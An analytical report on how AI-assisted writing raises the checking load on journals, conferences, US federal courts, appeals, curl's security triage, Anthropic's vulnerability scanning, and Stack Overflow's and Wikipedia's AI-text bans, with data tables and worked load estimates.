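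*Organization Science*, a management journal, let a group of researchers study its own records. Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *More Versus Better*, analysed all 6,957 first submissions from January 2021 to February 2026, along with the editors' decisions. They ran the abstracts through Pangram, a program that estimates how much of a text AI wrote. Pangram rated nearly all the abstracts from before ChatGPT as human, which suggests that it raises few false alarms. The submissions since then fared as follows:

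| Estimated AI score of the abstract | Papers | Desk-rejected | Invited to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% |
| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% |
| Over 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% |

Papers with a little AI writing did as well as those with almost none. Papers that scored above 30% for AI writing did much worse. They made up 25% of submissions, 18% of the papers that editors sent to reviewers and 11% of those that received an invitation to revise. So the editors kept some of the extra load away from reviewers, but not all of it.

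AI may not have made these papers worse. When Gartenberg and colleagues compared papers by the same author, AI use no longer had a statistically significant effect on decisions. Perhaps the heaviest users would have written weak papers anyway. But the comparison isn't a strong test, because 11,887 authors produced fewer than 7,000 papers, so few of them can have submitted often. Pangram also can't detect whether AI ran the analysis or wrote the code, so some of the "human" papers may have relied heavily on AI.

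AI-assisted papers are also overrepresented among the weaker submissions to three large machine-learning conferences, according to *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026), which covers more than 125,000 paper-review pairs.

But the share of low ratings at ICLR stayed near a third between 2023 and 2025, Arbuzov and colleagues found, which doesn't look like a flood of bad papers. The share of papers averaging 6 or more, just above the acceptance threshold, fell from 21% to 13%, though their number rose by about half because the pool grew 2.4 times. Either ICLR received many more middling papers or its reviewers became reluctant to give high marks, and the ratings don't show which. Middling papers take a lot of work to handle, because an editor can't dismiss them at a glance and reviewers often disagree about them.

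A paper can also be competent but add nothing new. About 12% (411) of the health-survey studies that Wang and colleagues describe were effectively redundant. If each received two six-hour reviews, reviewers would have spent nearly 5,000 hours on them. A reviewer who checked one of these papers for errors might find none, because the problem is that other papers already report much the same thing.

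### When good prose stops showing care

Well-written papers used to be better on average, because authors who took care over their sentences had usually taken care over their statistics too. Both took time, but now the writing takes almost none. According to his account in the blog post *Flooded Zones Part 1* (2026), Raphael Wimmer, a computer scientist at the University of Regensburg, needed only 54 seconds to write up an experiment he had never performed, using an OpenAI tool called Prism. In Marketplace's *Academic journals are flooded with AI submissions* (2026), Anna Wexler, who edits a bioethics journal, describes articles that have acquired a "sheen" but whose arguments aren't quite there.

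According to Particle.news' *LLMs Boost Research Output but Undercut Acceptance Rates, Science Study Finds*, Kusumegi and colleagues (2025) studied 2.1 million preprints, which are papers that authors post before peer review. They found that more complex prose went with a better chance of later publication among papers written without AI, but that this relationship reversed among AI-assisted papers.

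The readability of abstracts at *Organization Science* was steady from 2013 to 2022, but by January 2026 they were 1.28 standard deviations harder to read than five years earlier, on a scale based on word and sentence length. AI-heavy abstracts hedged less and gave more specifics, but they also used more jargon. Elaborate prose is therefore a mild warning sign for now, though it will soon stop being one if authors learn to ask AI for plainer sentences.

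Quick screening suffers most from this, because someone with a few minutes per paper has little besides the writing to judge by. Suppose that 70 of every 100 papers are careful and 30 are careless, and that an editor sends every well-written paper to reviewers. If 80% of the careful papers and 30% of the careless ones are well written, reviewers receive 56 careful papers and 9 careless ones. If AI raises both percentages to 90%, they receive 63 and 27. Reviewers then have 38% more papers to read with no increase in submissions, and the careless share rises from 14% to 30%, the same as with no screening. But seven careful papers that the editor would have rejected for bad English now reach reviewers too.

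A reviewer who works through the argument loses much less. Acceptance at ICLR never depended mainly on prose. Bichler and Gopal estimate that a paper's presentation score counts about a third as much as its contribution score. *Twice-Told Critiques* found that complaints about clarity fell from 24% of all criticisms in ICLR reviews in 2020–2022 to 10% in 2027. The papers may have become clearer, or reviewers may have started using AI tools that check for other things.

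People who screen papers disagree in practice about how bad the problem is. Paul Ginsparg, a co-founder of arXiv, has said that AI slop often "can't be discriminated just by looking at abstract", or even by skimming the whole paper. Yet the editors of *Organization Science* desk-rejected 70% of the most heavily AI-written papers, probably without recognising them as AI-written. Those editors know the field and judge whether a paper is good enough for one journal, while arXiv's moderators apply a lower standard to far more papers. Quick screening can probably still work where the screener has the time and knowledge to judge the argument.

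Editors could instead ask for something harder to imitate than prose, such as more experiments or a more ambitious question. In Achim's model this helps at first, but reviewers have to check whatever the authors add. As papers become easier to produce, editors have to demand ever more to distinguish good papers from weak ones as well as before, until the checking would take more time than reviewers have. If editors in the model can observe quality directly, however, making papers easier to produce either increases the amount of verified knowledge or leaves it unchanged.

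### How much of the growth AI caused

Wang and colleagues point out that evidence that AI makes papers easier to write doesn't show that it caused the rise in submissions. Other causes are easy to find. The Scholarly Kitchen's author sees the surge mainly as evidence of a strain between researchers and peer review that existed before AI made it visible.

Kusumegi and colleagues tried to measure AI's effect by comparing authors' output before and after they adopted it. Output rose by more than 36% on arXiv, by about 53% on the biology server bioRxiv and by nearly 60% on SSRN, which mostly serves the social sciences. The gains were largest among researchers likely to face a language barrier.

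A comparison like this depends on knowing when each author started using AI. Researchers generally can't observe that, so they infer it from the first paper that looks AI-written, and this can create a rise out of nothing. Suppose an author posts a paper in one month out of five. Since ChatGPT appeared, the author has used AI on every paper without getting any faster, and a detector flags 30% of the papers. The months before the first flagged paper can, by definition, contain only unflagged ones. In each of those months, the chance of a paper is

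(0.2 × 0.7) ÷ (1 − 0.2 × 0.3) ≈ 0.149

After the first flagged paper, the chance is 0.2 again, so the author's output seems to rise by 34% even though AI had no effect on it. Comparing this author with people the detector never flags doesn't correct this, because by the same arithmetic their output stays at 0.149 throughout.

An apparent rise of about a third is weak evidence of a real one unless the study has ruled out this problem. The published estimates may still be right, and there is also an opposite error, because a comparison group with many undetected AI users would make AI's effect look too small.

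Submissions to *Organization Science* rose by 42% between two 23-month periods, compared with a 20% surge during the Covid pandemic. Gartenberg and colleagues attribute nearly all of the 42% to AI, because papers with little AI writing became rarer while papers with more of it became more common. But the same shift occurs when authors who would have submitted anyway start using AI. Once most authors use AI, growth from any cause will show up as growth in AI-assisted papers. The earlier period also ran to November 2023, so it included ChatGPT's first year.

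Their evidence about incentives is more persuasive. In 2005 the University of Texas at Dallas began ranking business schools by their publications in a short list of journals, and some schools responded by publishing much more in them. Gartenberg and colleagues matched 48 of these schools with 48 that had similar earlier records but responded less. After ChatGPT appeared, AI writing in submissions increased more at the schools that had responded to the ranking. AI seems to add the most papers where employers count them, though this comparison doesn't measure how many it added.

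Evidence from ICLR suggests that AI writing was not the main cause of the earlier growth. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* detected substantial AI modification in only 3.31% of papers at the 2025 conference, or about 380, while the conference had grown by almost 4,500 papers that year. Even if all 380 existed only because of AI, they would account for less than a tenth of the increase. But the detector may have missed many more, and AI may have sped up coding and experiments without leaving a trace in the text.

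The jump in 2026 is harder to explain without AI. ICLR received about 14,000 more papers for its 2027 conference than its 2023–2025 trend would predict, and arXiv's count also rose sharply in 2026. Arbuzov and colleagues say that their data can't test whether AI was responsible. But Boboris reports that submissions per author per month rose sharply across open repositories, which an influx of new researchers would not produce. AI is the most likely reason that each author is suddenly submitting so many more papers, but no study has established what share of the rise it explains.

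Conference organizers planning for next year need to know whether growth comes from more authors or from more papers per author. AAAI could triple its committee because it could recruit reviewers from the 75,000 people who wrote its papers. If those same people each submit twice as many papers, the conference will have twice as much to review and no new authors to recruit.

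## Measuring the load on courts, appeals and security teams

Unlike a journal editor, who can reject a paper without showing that it is wrong, a court can't turn a lawsuit away so easily. The other side has to answer the complaint or ask the judge to dismiss it, and the judge has to rule. US federal courts cannot simply decline to hear cases, as Shah and Levy (2026) point out in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, and only Congress can add federal judges. The hours available for checking are therefore nearly fixed, and extra filings add directly to the load.

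### Lawsuits without lawyers

For about two decades, people without lawyers (pro se litigants) appeared in roughly 11% of federal civil cases, leaving out prisoners' cases and mass litigation. The share reached 14.5% in fiscal 2024 and 16.8% in fiscal 2025. Shah and Levy give the counts up to 2025, and eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) adds a partial one for 2026:

| Fiscal year | Cases without a lawyer |
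|---|---|
| 2005–2022 (average) | 23,210 |
| 2023 | 27,370 |
| 2024 | 31,478 |
| 2025 | 41,490 |
| 2026, as of May | 29,323 |

The 2026 figure is slightly ahead of the 2025 pace even if it includes all of May. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) used about 2.8 million filings and found nearly the same result for plaintiffs, a rise from 11.33% to 16.94%.

The pattern is what one would expect if AI made complaints easier to write. Almost all the growth came from plaintiffs without lawyers, who choose whether to go to court. Their cases nearly doubled, from an average of 19,705 a year in 2015–2022 to 39,167 in 2025, while cases in which only the defendant lacked a lawyer became rarer. The rise was too widespread for a change in local rules to explain, since all but six states exceeded their highest pre-ChatGPT annual count. Shah and Levy ran 1,600 complaints through Pangram, an AI-text detector,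 and the share flagged as containing AI-generated text rose from 1.0% in 2023 to 18.0% in early 2026. Pangram wrongly flagged only one of the 800 older complaints.

Shah and Levy don't claim to have proved that AI caused the rise, because everyone got the tools at once, leaving no group without them for comparison. A text detector also misses anyone who asked a chatbot whether they had a case and then wrote the complaint themselves.

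The growth was concentrated in civil rights, consumer credit, foreclosure and similar disputes, where much of the work is setting out the facts. It was almost absent from patent and securities cases. Shah and Levy explain this with a simple model. A litigant hires a lawyer if the lawyer's value to them, V, is at least the price, p. V includes both the better expected result and the effort saved. If AI reduces V by an amount a, litigants whose V was between p and p + a now do better alone. Suppose a lawyer costs $10,000 and AI does $2,000 worth of the job. Someone who valued the lawyer at $11,000 will now go without, but someone with a patent dispute who valued the lawyer at $50,000 will still hire one. The rise is therefore largest in the kinds of case where many people had found a lawyer only just worth hiring.

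These people may be using AI in place of a lawyer, or they may be people who wouldn't have sued without it. Only the second group adds cases. The number of cases with lawyers on both sides didn't fall, which suggests that many of the new plaintiffs wouldn't otherwise have sued, though other cases with lawyers may have replaced those whose plaintiffs switched to AI.

### What each case demands

The share of pro se cases that ended within 180 days stayed in its pre-pandemic range, so quicker dismissals did not offset the growth in cases. Shah and Levy also counted docket entries, which record every motion, response, order and hearing. An average pro se case used to generate 16.9 entries in its first 180 days. By the second quarter of 2025 it generated 23.3, or 38% more. Total entries from these cases rose by 158% per court, which implies about 87% more cases per court. The growth in cases therefore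 accounts for somewhat more of the increase than the added activity within each case.

An estimate of the load from filings alone would have missed the 38%. AI can write the motions that follow a complaint as easily as the complaint itself. Docket entries are only a rough measure of staff time, since a one-line scheduling order and a thirty-page motion each count once. Entry counts may understate the burden, because judges have to give filings by people without lawyers a generous reading and often explain procedure to them.

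Defendants also bear legal costs. *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* (Strom, 2026) reports that Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, found 49% more pro se employment suits in 2025 than in 2024. An employer has to pay its lawyers to answer even a hopeless complaint, while the plaintiff may have worked on it for only an evening and paid little more than the $405 filing fee.

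The new cases don't seem much worse than the old ones, even though one would expect weaker claims from people who sue only because it has become easy. Shah and Levy found little change in how cases ended, and MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* reports more filings without more success. But success was already rare. Pro se plaintiffs lost 96% of the time from 1998 to 2017, according to ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets*.

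If that rate still held and applied to every suit, the rise in plaintiffs' cases would have increased the number of winners from about 790 to about 1,570 a year, and the number of losers from about 18,900 to about 37,600. The real figures will differ because many suits settle. But if cases double and the success rate stays constant, twice as many people with good claims win, and courts and defendants deal with about 24 more losing claims for each additional winner.

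### Invented citations

The best-known AI errors in court are citations of cases that don't exist. Charlotin keeps a public list of decisions about such errors, *AI Hallucination Cases*. It includes *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case from June 2023 in which a lawyer had used ChatGPT. The list had about 712 decisions by late December 2025, around 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Vaquill (2026), a legal software company, reported that it had 2,184 by 10 October 2026, including 1,492 from the United States.

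That is about five additions a day. Some may be older decisions that readers sent in, and judges may have become more alert to invented citations. The list also omits invented cases that nobody noticed. But even several times as many additions would be few compared with the 41,490 pro se suits that reached the federal courts in one year, even though the list also covers lawyers and other courts. Judges complain that invented citations distract from the merits, but most of the added load probably comes from filings whose citations are real.

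One US state now requires filers to verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). This puts the work of checking back on the filer, but it won't help much if the filer uses another AI tool to check, since specialised legal research systems hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time in a 2025 study that the library cites. Checking that a case exists is also easier than checking that it supports the argument, which requires someone to read it.

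### Appeals against wrong decisions

People also use AI to challenge decisions made by insurers, benefits offices and planning authorities. A large number of challenges can be good, because some of those decisions are wrong and the people they harmed could not previously afford to contest them.

Suppose an insurer refuses 10,000 claims a year, 2,000 of them wrongly. Contesting a refusal is tiresome, so only 100 people appeal, and 50 win. Once AI makes appeals easy to write, 1,000 people appeal, and 300 win.

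| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals | 100 | 1,000 |
| Successful appeals | 50 | 300 |
| Success rate | 50% | 30% |
| Share of wrong refusals corrected | 2.5% | 15% |

The falling success rate is weak evidence that AI has only added junk appeals, because 250 of the 900 extra appeals were right and the insurer is now correcting six times as many of its mistakes. Shavell's case for appeals assumed that people without a real grievance would mostly be deterred from appealing. AI weakens that deterrent, but it had also been stopping nearly everyone with a good case. An institution in this position should check the success rate of the additional appeals and, if it is high, put some of its effort into making fewer wrong decisions.

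Federal lawsuits give limited evidence about the last stage of this process. Shah and Levy split case types into a "simple" half and a "complex" half by how often people handled them without a lawyer before AI. Reviews of decisions by other bodies, such as refusals of disability benefits, made up 30% of the complex half and 6% of the simple half. The share of complex cases handled without a lawyer barely changed, perhaps because a claimant seeking a review has to find a legal error in an existing record instead of telling a story. This result is weak evidence about appeals in general, since most complex cases aren't reviews, and a claimant usually reaches federal court only after losing at earlier stages, where a letter may be enough. AI systems can also read long records, so the difference may not last.

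### curl and its security reports

curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, with perhaps thirty billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and almost everything else that goes online. A small team maintains it under Daniel Stenberg, who founded it. Anyone can report a security flaw, and until early 2026 curl paid for real ones.

During 2025 the curl team received more and more AI-written reports of flaws that didn't exist. LWN, a news site about open-source software, describes Stenberg's attempts to stop them. He asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped a little. At the end of January 2026 curl stopped paying for reports.

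The false reports then largely disappeared, but the total number of reports rose. Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (April 2026) put the rate at about double that of 2025, which was itself more than double that of earlier years. Between 15% and 16% of reports described a real vulnerability, at least as high a share as in 2024, and many more described ordinary bugs. Almost every report involved AI.

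Ending the payments may have driven away people who only wanted money, but it can't explain why so many more good reports arrived. Better AI tools are the more likely reason. Maintainers of other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg that they saw the same trend, regardless of how they had handled payments.

On one Thursday in May, curl received 18 reports in 24 hours, as many as it used to get in two months, according to Stenberg's weekly email of 18 May 2026. For each report, somebody has to verify the claim, judge how serious it is, write a fix, find out when the flaw first appeared, write a public advisory and correspond with the reporter. Stenberg was spending almost all his time on this, on top of a 50-hour working week.

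In *curl summer of bliss* (2026), Stenberg announced that the curl project would accept no vulnerability reports in July, except from customers with support contracts. In *What the bliss taught us* (2026), he called the pause possibly the project's best decision in a long while. The maintainers rested and got back to reviewing new features and improving documentation, work that the reports had pushed aside. A load calculation that counts only the hours spent on reports would leave out this neglected work.

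The July pause didn't reduce the number of undiscovered flaws in curl. *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the October release fixed 22 vulnerabilities. One was a serious flaw that could, in rare conditions, let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. A researcher at the AI company Anthropic found it with an AI scanner and reported it on 15 September. If the report had come on 1 July, it would have waited a month. The pause seems to have done no harm, but a project can't know in advance which months are safe for one.

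Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report minor flaws in public, as Stenberg explains in *Scrutinize our assessments* and an earlier post. He admits that this doesn't reduce the work per report and gives attackers slightly more time, but he hopes outsiders will share the work. The team can't ignore minor vulnerabilities either, because someone else could register them by appealing to the international system that catalogues them. Instead, the team has become stricter about what it calls a vulnerability.

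In November, Anthropic's scanner sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's verdicts:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Real vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

Only five reports in this batch (11%) were what they claimed to be, but 41 (91%) identified a real problem. The second figure matters more for the workload. When Stenberg wrote, 11 of the 41 problems still needed a fix. Some reports included a usable patch, but more often a person had to work through an overlong text and write one. Users had never run into most of the bugs. Stenberg was grateful enough for the help, but he said curl might reconsider taking part if the findings remained so trivial.

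By then the team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026. In April, Stenberg had expected to publish closer to 50 in the whole year.

### When repairs fall behind

In June 2026 the security company VulnCheck said that vulnerability reports were also overwhelming both open-source projects and the teams that handle them at software vendors. Attackers exploit only a small share of known vulnerabilities, but defenders have to look at a flaw before they can tell whether it is harmless.

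Anthropic's search for flaws in open-source software is the easiest place to see where the work piles up, because the company publishes counts for each stage. These are from 2 November, as given by Anthropic (2026):

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the AI found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
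| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports to maintainers without an outside review, so only 1,862 came from the firms' confirmed findings. Many confirmed flaws hadn't reached maintainers. Anthropic says human review is the step that limits how fast it can report flaws, and fewer than a fifth of the possible flaws had been reviewed.

The firms confirmed 94% of what they reviewed, but that figure includes duplicates and real bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). Maintainers also rated the findings as less severe than Anthropic's model did. Among findings rated by both, the model rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers gave 51.3% those ratings (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). In an earlier scan of curl, Anthropic's Mythos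 model listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, and after some hours of work the curl team agreed with one. That scan is described in the same collection of posts as Stenberg's *ignore the slop*.

Even so, most of the reports seem to describe real problems, and repairs are far behind. A copy of the dashboard's text posted on the security mailing list Openwall (2026) shows that by 22 May Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and maintainers had patched 97. Over the next 164 days the totals grew by 3,491 reports and 532 patches, or about 21 reports and 3 patches a day. The patched share doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number of unpatched flaws tripled from about 1,500 to almost 4,500.

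Dividing new reports by new patches gives a load on repair of about 6.6. This overestimates the long-run load, because patches take time and many of the reports were recent. Anthropic also removed duplicates from its totals in November, and maintainers may decide never to fix some flaws. But if maintainers had patched even half of the new reports, they would have released over 1,700 patches in that time.

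Anthropic's public ledger, which lists findings one by one, shows fewer fixes than its dashboard. Garrity of VulnCheck reviewed the ledger after an update in late August. It listed 202 flaws as fixed and another 2,096 as reported to maintainers, so about 9% were fixed. The dashboard showed 421 patches at the time. Garrity suspects poor record-keeping, so the number of repairs is less certain than the dashboard suggests.

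Waiting also wastes work. Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had already patched before Anthropic reported them. And fixing a flaw can bring in more reports. Stenberg says that whenever curl announces a fix, people run the fix through AI models to look for similar mistakes nearby or anything it missed.

### Checking time and repair time

A false claim takes up checking time. A true one takes up checking time and then repair time, which is often much longer. If N reports arrive, a check takes c hours, a repair takes r hours and a share q of the reports are true, the total work is

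N × (c + q × r)

Suppose a project receives 30 reports a month and needs two hours to check each report and ten hours to repair each real problem. The shares of real problems below are invented, though 60% is close to the combined share of vulnerabilities and ordinary bugs among curl's reports in 2026.

| | 5% of reports true | 60% of reports true |
|---|---|---|
| Checking | 60 hours | 60 hours |
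| Repair | 15 hours | 180 hours |
| Total | 75 hours | 240 hours |
| Hours a perfect filter for false reports would save | 57 (76%) | 24 (10%) |

The work more than tripled, although the number of reports did not rise, because far more of them were accurate and so required fixes. A perfect filter for false reports would have made the workload manageable when most reports were false, but it would help little once most are true. The project then needs people who can write fixes, reports that come with good patches, or a rule for which real problems it will leave unfixed.

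How much this matters depends on what an institution has to do after it accepts a claim. A journal has little left to do after accepting a sound paper, so more accurate authors would reduce its load. An insurer that loses an appeal mostly has to pay, which takes little time. A judge's position is closer to curl's, because a lawsuit with some merit can go on to evidence, hearings and perhaps a trial, while a hopeless one may end with a single order. If AI helps people without lawyers bring better cases, the courts will be fairer, but they will also be even busier.

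## Barring AI-written answers on Stack Overflow and Wikipedia

A website can refuse a text because AI wrote it, whereas a court has to deal with a lawsuit whoever wrote it. The website's moderators then only have to work out where an answer came from, not whether it is right. This saves time if a text's origin is easier to establish than its accuracy. Stack Overflow and Wikipedia have both banned most AI text, but they have had trouble proving which texts AI wrote.

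### Why Stack Overflow banned AI answers

Stack Overflow normally leaves most of the checking to its readers, who vote on answers. Users earn reputation points when their posts are upvoted, and those with enough points can edit other people's posts and vote to close or delete them. Volunteer moderators, most of them elected, handle flagged posts and can suspend accounts. The system works as long as somebody who can recognise a bad answer reads it before many people rely on it.

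Stack Overflow's moderators banned ChatGPT's answers on 5 December 2022, within a week of the chatbot's release. Their reasons, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, were that the answers were often wrong but looked as though they might be good, and that people who couldn't or wouldn't check them were posting thousands. Someone who knew the subject often had to read an answer in detail to find the mistake. The moderators also said ChatGPT's average rate of correct answers was "too low", according to Vice's *Stack Overflow Bans ChatGPT For Constantly Giving Wrong Answers*.

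The ban began as a temporary measure. It now covers all generative AI and everything on the site except users' profiles. Stack Overflow (2022) warns that it will penalise people for AI-written posts "even if the posts would otherwise be acceptable". Stack Exchange, the company behind the site, runs many similar sites on other subjects, and each decided for itself whether to have a ban, as a participant in *Community policy on AI-generated answers (e.g. ChatGPT)* explains.

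Later research supported the moderators' view of the early answers. Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2024), in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, gave ChatGPT 517 questions from the site and found incorrect information in 52% of its answers. In a small user study, participants overlooked the misinformation 39% of the time. Multiplying the two figures gives a rough estimate that one answer in five would contain an error that its reader would miss.

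Those figures describe the ChatGPT of 2023, and AI systems have become much better at programming since. Most of the AI-assisted security reports curl received in 2026 identified some real problem, though in 2025 the project had been overwhelmed by false ones. A ban removes about one good answer for every bad one when 52% of answers contain errors, but it would remove 19 for every bad one if only 5% did. So a site can't keep justifying a ban with error rates from 2023.

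There is still a case for keeping the ban. Anyone who wants a chatbot's answer can now ask a chatbot, so pasting one into Stack Overflow adds little even when it is right. Errors may also be harder to spot when they are rarer.

### The moderators' strike

On 29 May 2023 Stack Exchange told moderators to stop using AI detectors as evidence and to stop suspending people over AI use. It said the detectors had "egregious" false detection rates on its sites and were biasing suspensions against users with certain native languages (Stack Exchange, 2023).

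Many moderators went on strike. According to The Decoder, they objected that they could now act against AI content only in exceptional cases and that individual sites could no longer set their own policies. In IT Brew's *Stack Overflow moderators strike after being told to let the ChatGPT flow* (2023), a user called Mithical said the 127 striking moderators made up most of the busiest teams. The company called them a "small number", 22% of the total. Both could be right, since 22% of the moderators may do far more than 22% of the work.

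Stack Exchange then published the data behind its decision. Since ChatGPT's release, the share of frequent answerers who were suspended had risen from about 0.4% to 6.6%. The company reasoned that if each AI user posted three answers before being caught, so many suspensions implied at least 330 AI-written answers a week, but it measured fewer than 100. If these figures are right, moderators were suspending about 110 people a week when only about 33 could have been posting AI-written answers, so 70% of the suspensions were mistakes.

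This argument is weaker than it looks because it depends on the company's count of AI-written answers, and nobody knew how to measure that number. If the count missed two-thirds of them, the discrepancy disappears. Some Stack Overflow moderators also said they had given up on automated detectors within weeks of ChatGPT's release. The company often couldn't produce evidence for a suspension when someone appealed, but that may only mean moderators kept poor records.

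Even so, the moderators had no good way to show that they were right, because they were suspending people on evidence that outsiders couldn't check. Some of those people were experienced answerers, and when the site suspends one by mistake, it loses someone who checks answers as well as writes them.

Stack Exchange later replaced the May instructions with an interim policy, and Stack Overflow's ban remained in place.

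### How Wikipedia removes bad text

Wikipedia's editors judge a text mainly by its sources. Under the site's verifiability policy, the source cited for a claim should contain that claim. Volunteers called patrollers check new pages and recent edits, undo bad edits and propose unsuitable articles for deletion.

Editors normally discuss a disputed article for about a week. If nobody is likely to object, an editor can instead propose deletion and wait a few days. In the clearest cases an administrator can delete a page at once. Wikipedia's *Criteria for speedy deletion* limits this to a fixed list of cases, because only administrators can reverse a deletion. The Wikipedia essay *Field guide to proper speedy deletion* adds that a wrong request lengthens the administrators' queue and a wrong deletion can lead to a formal review.

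In August 2025 English Wikipedia made some AI-written pages eligible for speedy deletion, because a week of discussion is a lot of effort to spend on an article that took a minute to generate. An editor quoted in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt 'Speedy Deletion' Policy for AI Slop Articles* said that quickly generated bogus content is a problem "if we don't have a way to delete it just as quickly".

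The rule applies to text with signs that nobody read it before posting it. These include leftover chatbot phrases such as "Here is your Wikipedia article on" and citations that are invented or unrelated to the subject, according to Slashdot's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt 'Speedy Deletion' Policy for AI Slop Articles*. Typical AI phrasing or punctuation is not enough by itself, according to *How Wikipedia is fighting AI slop content*. An administrator can check for these signs in a minute or two and is unlikely to delete careful work by mistake. But a contributor can remove the stray phrase in seconds and leave the rest unchanged.

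### From banning articles to removing them in bulk

A Wikipedia guideline of November 2025, quoted in Willison (2025), said only that editors should not use language models to write new articles from scratch. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) reports that more than 40 editors discussed a replacement in March 2026 and overwhelmingly supported it. Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models now prohibits using them to generate or rewrite any article text. Editors may still take suggestions from AI on their own prose and, under separate rules, use it for translation.

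An editor told 404 Media (*Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*) that before the March vote, more and more reports to administrators were about AI and editors "were being overwhelmed". The speedy deletion rule had by then been in effect for seven months, so faster deletion hadn't solved the problem. The rule applied only to whole pages, not to AI-written paragraphs in existing articles.

By June 2026 Wikipedia had a more drastic guideline, *Presumptive removal of AI-generated content*, which lets editors undo a whole series of someone's edits without reviewing each one. The person must have been blocked for AI use, become inactive, agreed to the clean-up or been the subject of a community decision. The edits must also match the timing and pattern of others that were very likely AI-written. When that person is an article's only significant author, an administrator can delete the article if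 nobody objects within five days. Anyone may restore the text, but only after reviewing all of it and its sources.

This greatly reduces the load on checkers. If someone has made 200 suspect edits and comparing each with its sources takes 15 minutes, checking them all would take 50 hours. Checking 10 to establish a pattern takes two and a half hours. The other 190 can then be removed unchecked, and anyone who wants them back has to check them. But some accurate edits will be removed too, and perhaps nobody will care enough to restore them.

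Volunteers still do much of the work of finding AI text by hand. WikiProject AI Cleanup, a group of editors who find and fix such text, began in 2023 after some of them noticed unnatural writing spreading, as 404 Media reported in *The Editors Protecting Wikipedia from AI Hoaxes*. Besides looking for stock phrases, they now check editing histories and open the cited sources, according to 林 (2026), in *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源*. In an article on a species of beetle, they found AI-written paragraphs that cited real German and French sources, but the sources were off topic, and the French one was about a different creature.

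Neither approach stops an editor from citing an AI-written source. LaLIST's *Sites d'infos générés par IA* (2026) reports that Wikipedia found over 30,000 references to 2,187 French-language news sites that the news outlet Next had identified as largely AI-generated. A person can write every word of an article, cite such a site accurately and still put an AI system's mistake into the encyclopedia. The claim will pass a check against its source, because the source does contain it. Editors have to judge whether the source is reliable, and Next's list has about 20,000 such sites.

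### Whether the sources support the text

Wiki Education trains students and academics to edit Wikipedia, and it brings in about 19% of English Wikipedia's new active editors. *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* reports that the organisation used Pangram, the AI-text detector that researchers also used on court complaints and management papers, to scan 3,078 articles created through its programmes since 2022. Pangram flagged 178, all created after ChatGPT's release. About half the organisation's staff then spent a month checking the flagged articles.

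They expected to find invented sources, but only 7% of the flagged articles had any. More than two-thirds failed verification because the cited sources existed and looked relevant but didn't contain the claims. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence had this problem. A program that only checked whether each source exists would therefore have caught about a tenth of the bad articles, and someone had to read the sources to find the rest.

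The staff didn't check a comparison group of articles that Pangram had classified as human-written. A reader raised this in a Hacker News discussion started by ColinWright (2026), adding that Wikipedia has always had citations that don't support the text. The objection is fair, because without a comparison nobody can say how much more often the AI-written articles fail. Still, a student who had read the sources would be unlikely to write an article in which almost no citation supports its sentence.

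From autumn 2025, Wiki Education ran participants' edits through Pangram in near real time and emailed anyone whose text it flagged. Staff had expected 25% of participants to add AI text to live articles if earlier trends continued, but Pangram detected it from only 5%. *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026), Wiki Education's update six months later, reports that the share of student content flagged, including drafts and exercises as well as live articles, had fallen to just above 10%.

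The 25% is an extrapolation, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Some students may also have learned to disguise AI text, and Wiki Education says it has no good way to estimate how much Pangram misses. But the emails reached students early, often during practice exercises, and explained what was wrong with the text. This was gentler than suspending people, and it probably helped.

Wiki Education treats an AI-writing flag as a reason to check the text against its sources. Staff remove the flagged text from live articles and ask its author to quote the source passage behind each claim. If the author can do that, the text may go back whether or not a chatbot wrote it, although Wikipedia's own guideline is stricter.

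Newer models have not removed the need for this. Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, said in June 2026 that invented claims had become less common but the problem was still "very, very bad" (Kitson, 2026, *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*). In Wiki Education's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026), its technology chief, Sage Ross, says current models can get facts right and suggest relevant sources, but usually fail to connect a particular claim to a particular source. Someone who knows the subject may therefore find nothing false in an AI-written paragraph and miss that its citations don't support its claims.

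### What a detector score means

A ban on AI text has to rest on some way of recognising it. The guide of Wikipedia's WikiProject AI Cleanup tells editors not to trust their instincts too much, because even heavy users of language models judge correctly only about 90% of the time. How many innocent people this affects depends on how common AI text is. If a spotter is right about 90% of AI articles and 90% of human ones:

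| Share of articles that AI wrote | Share of accusations that are wrong |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10% |
| 20% | 31% |
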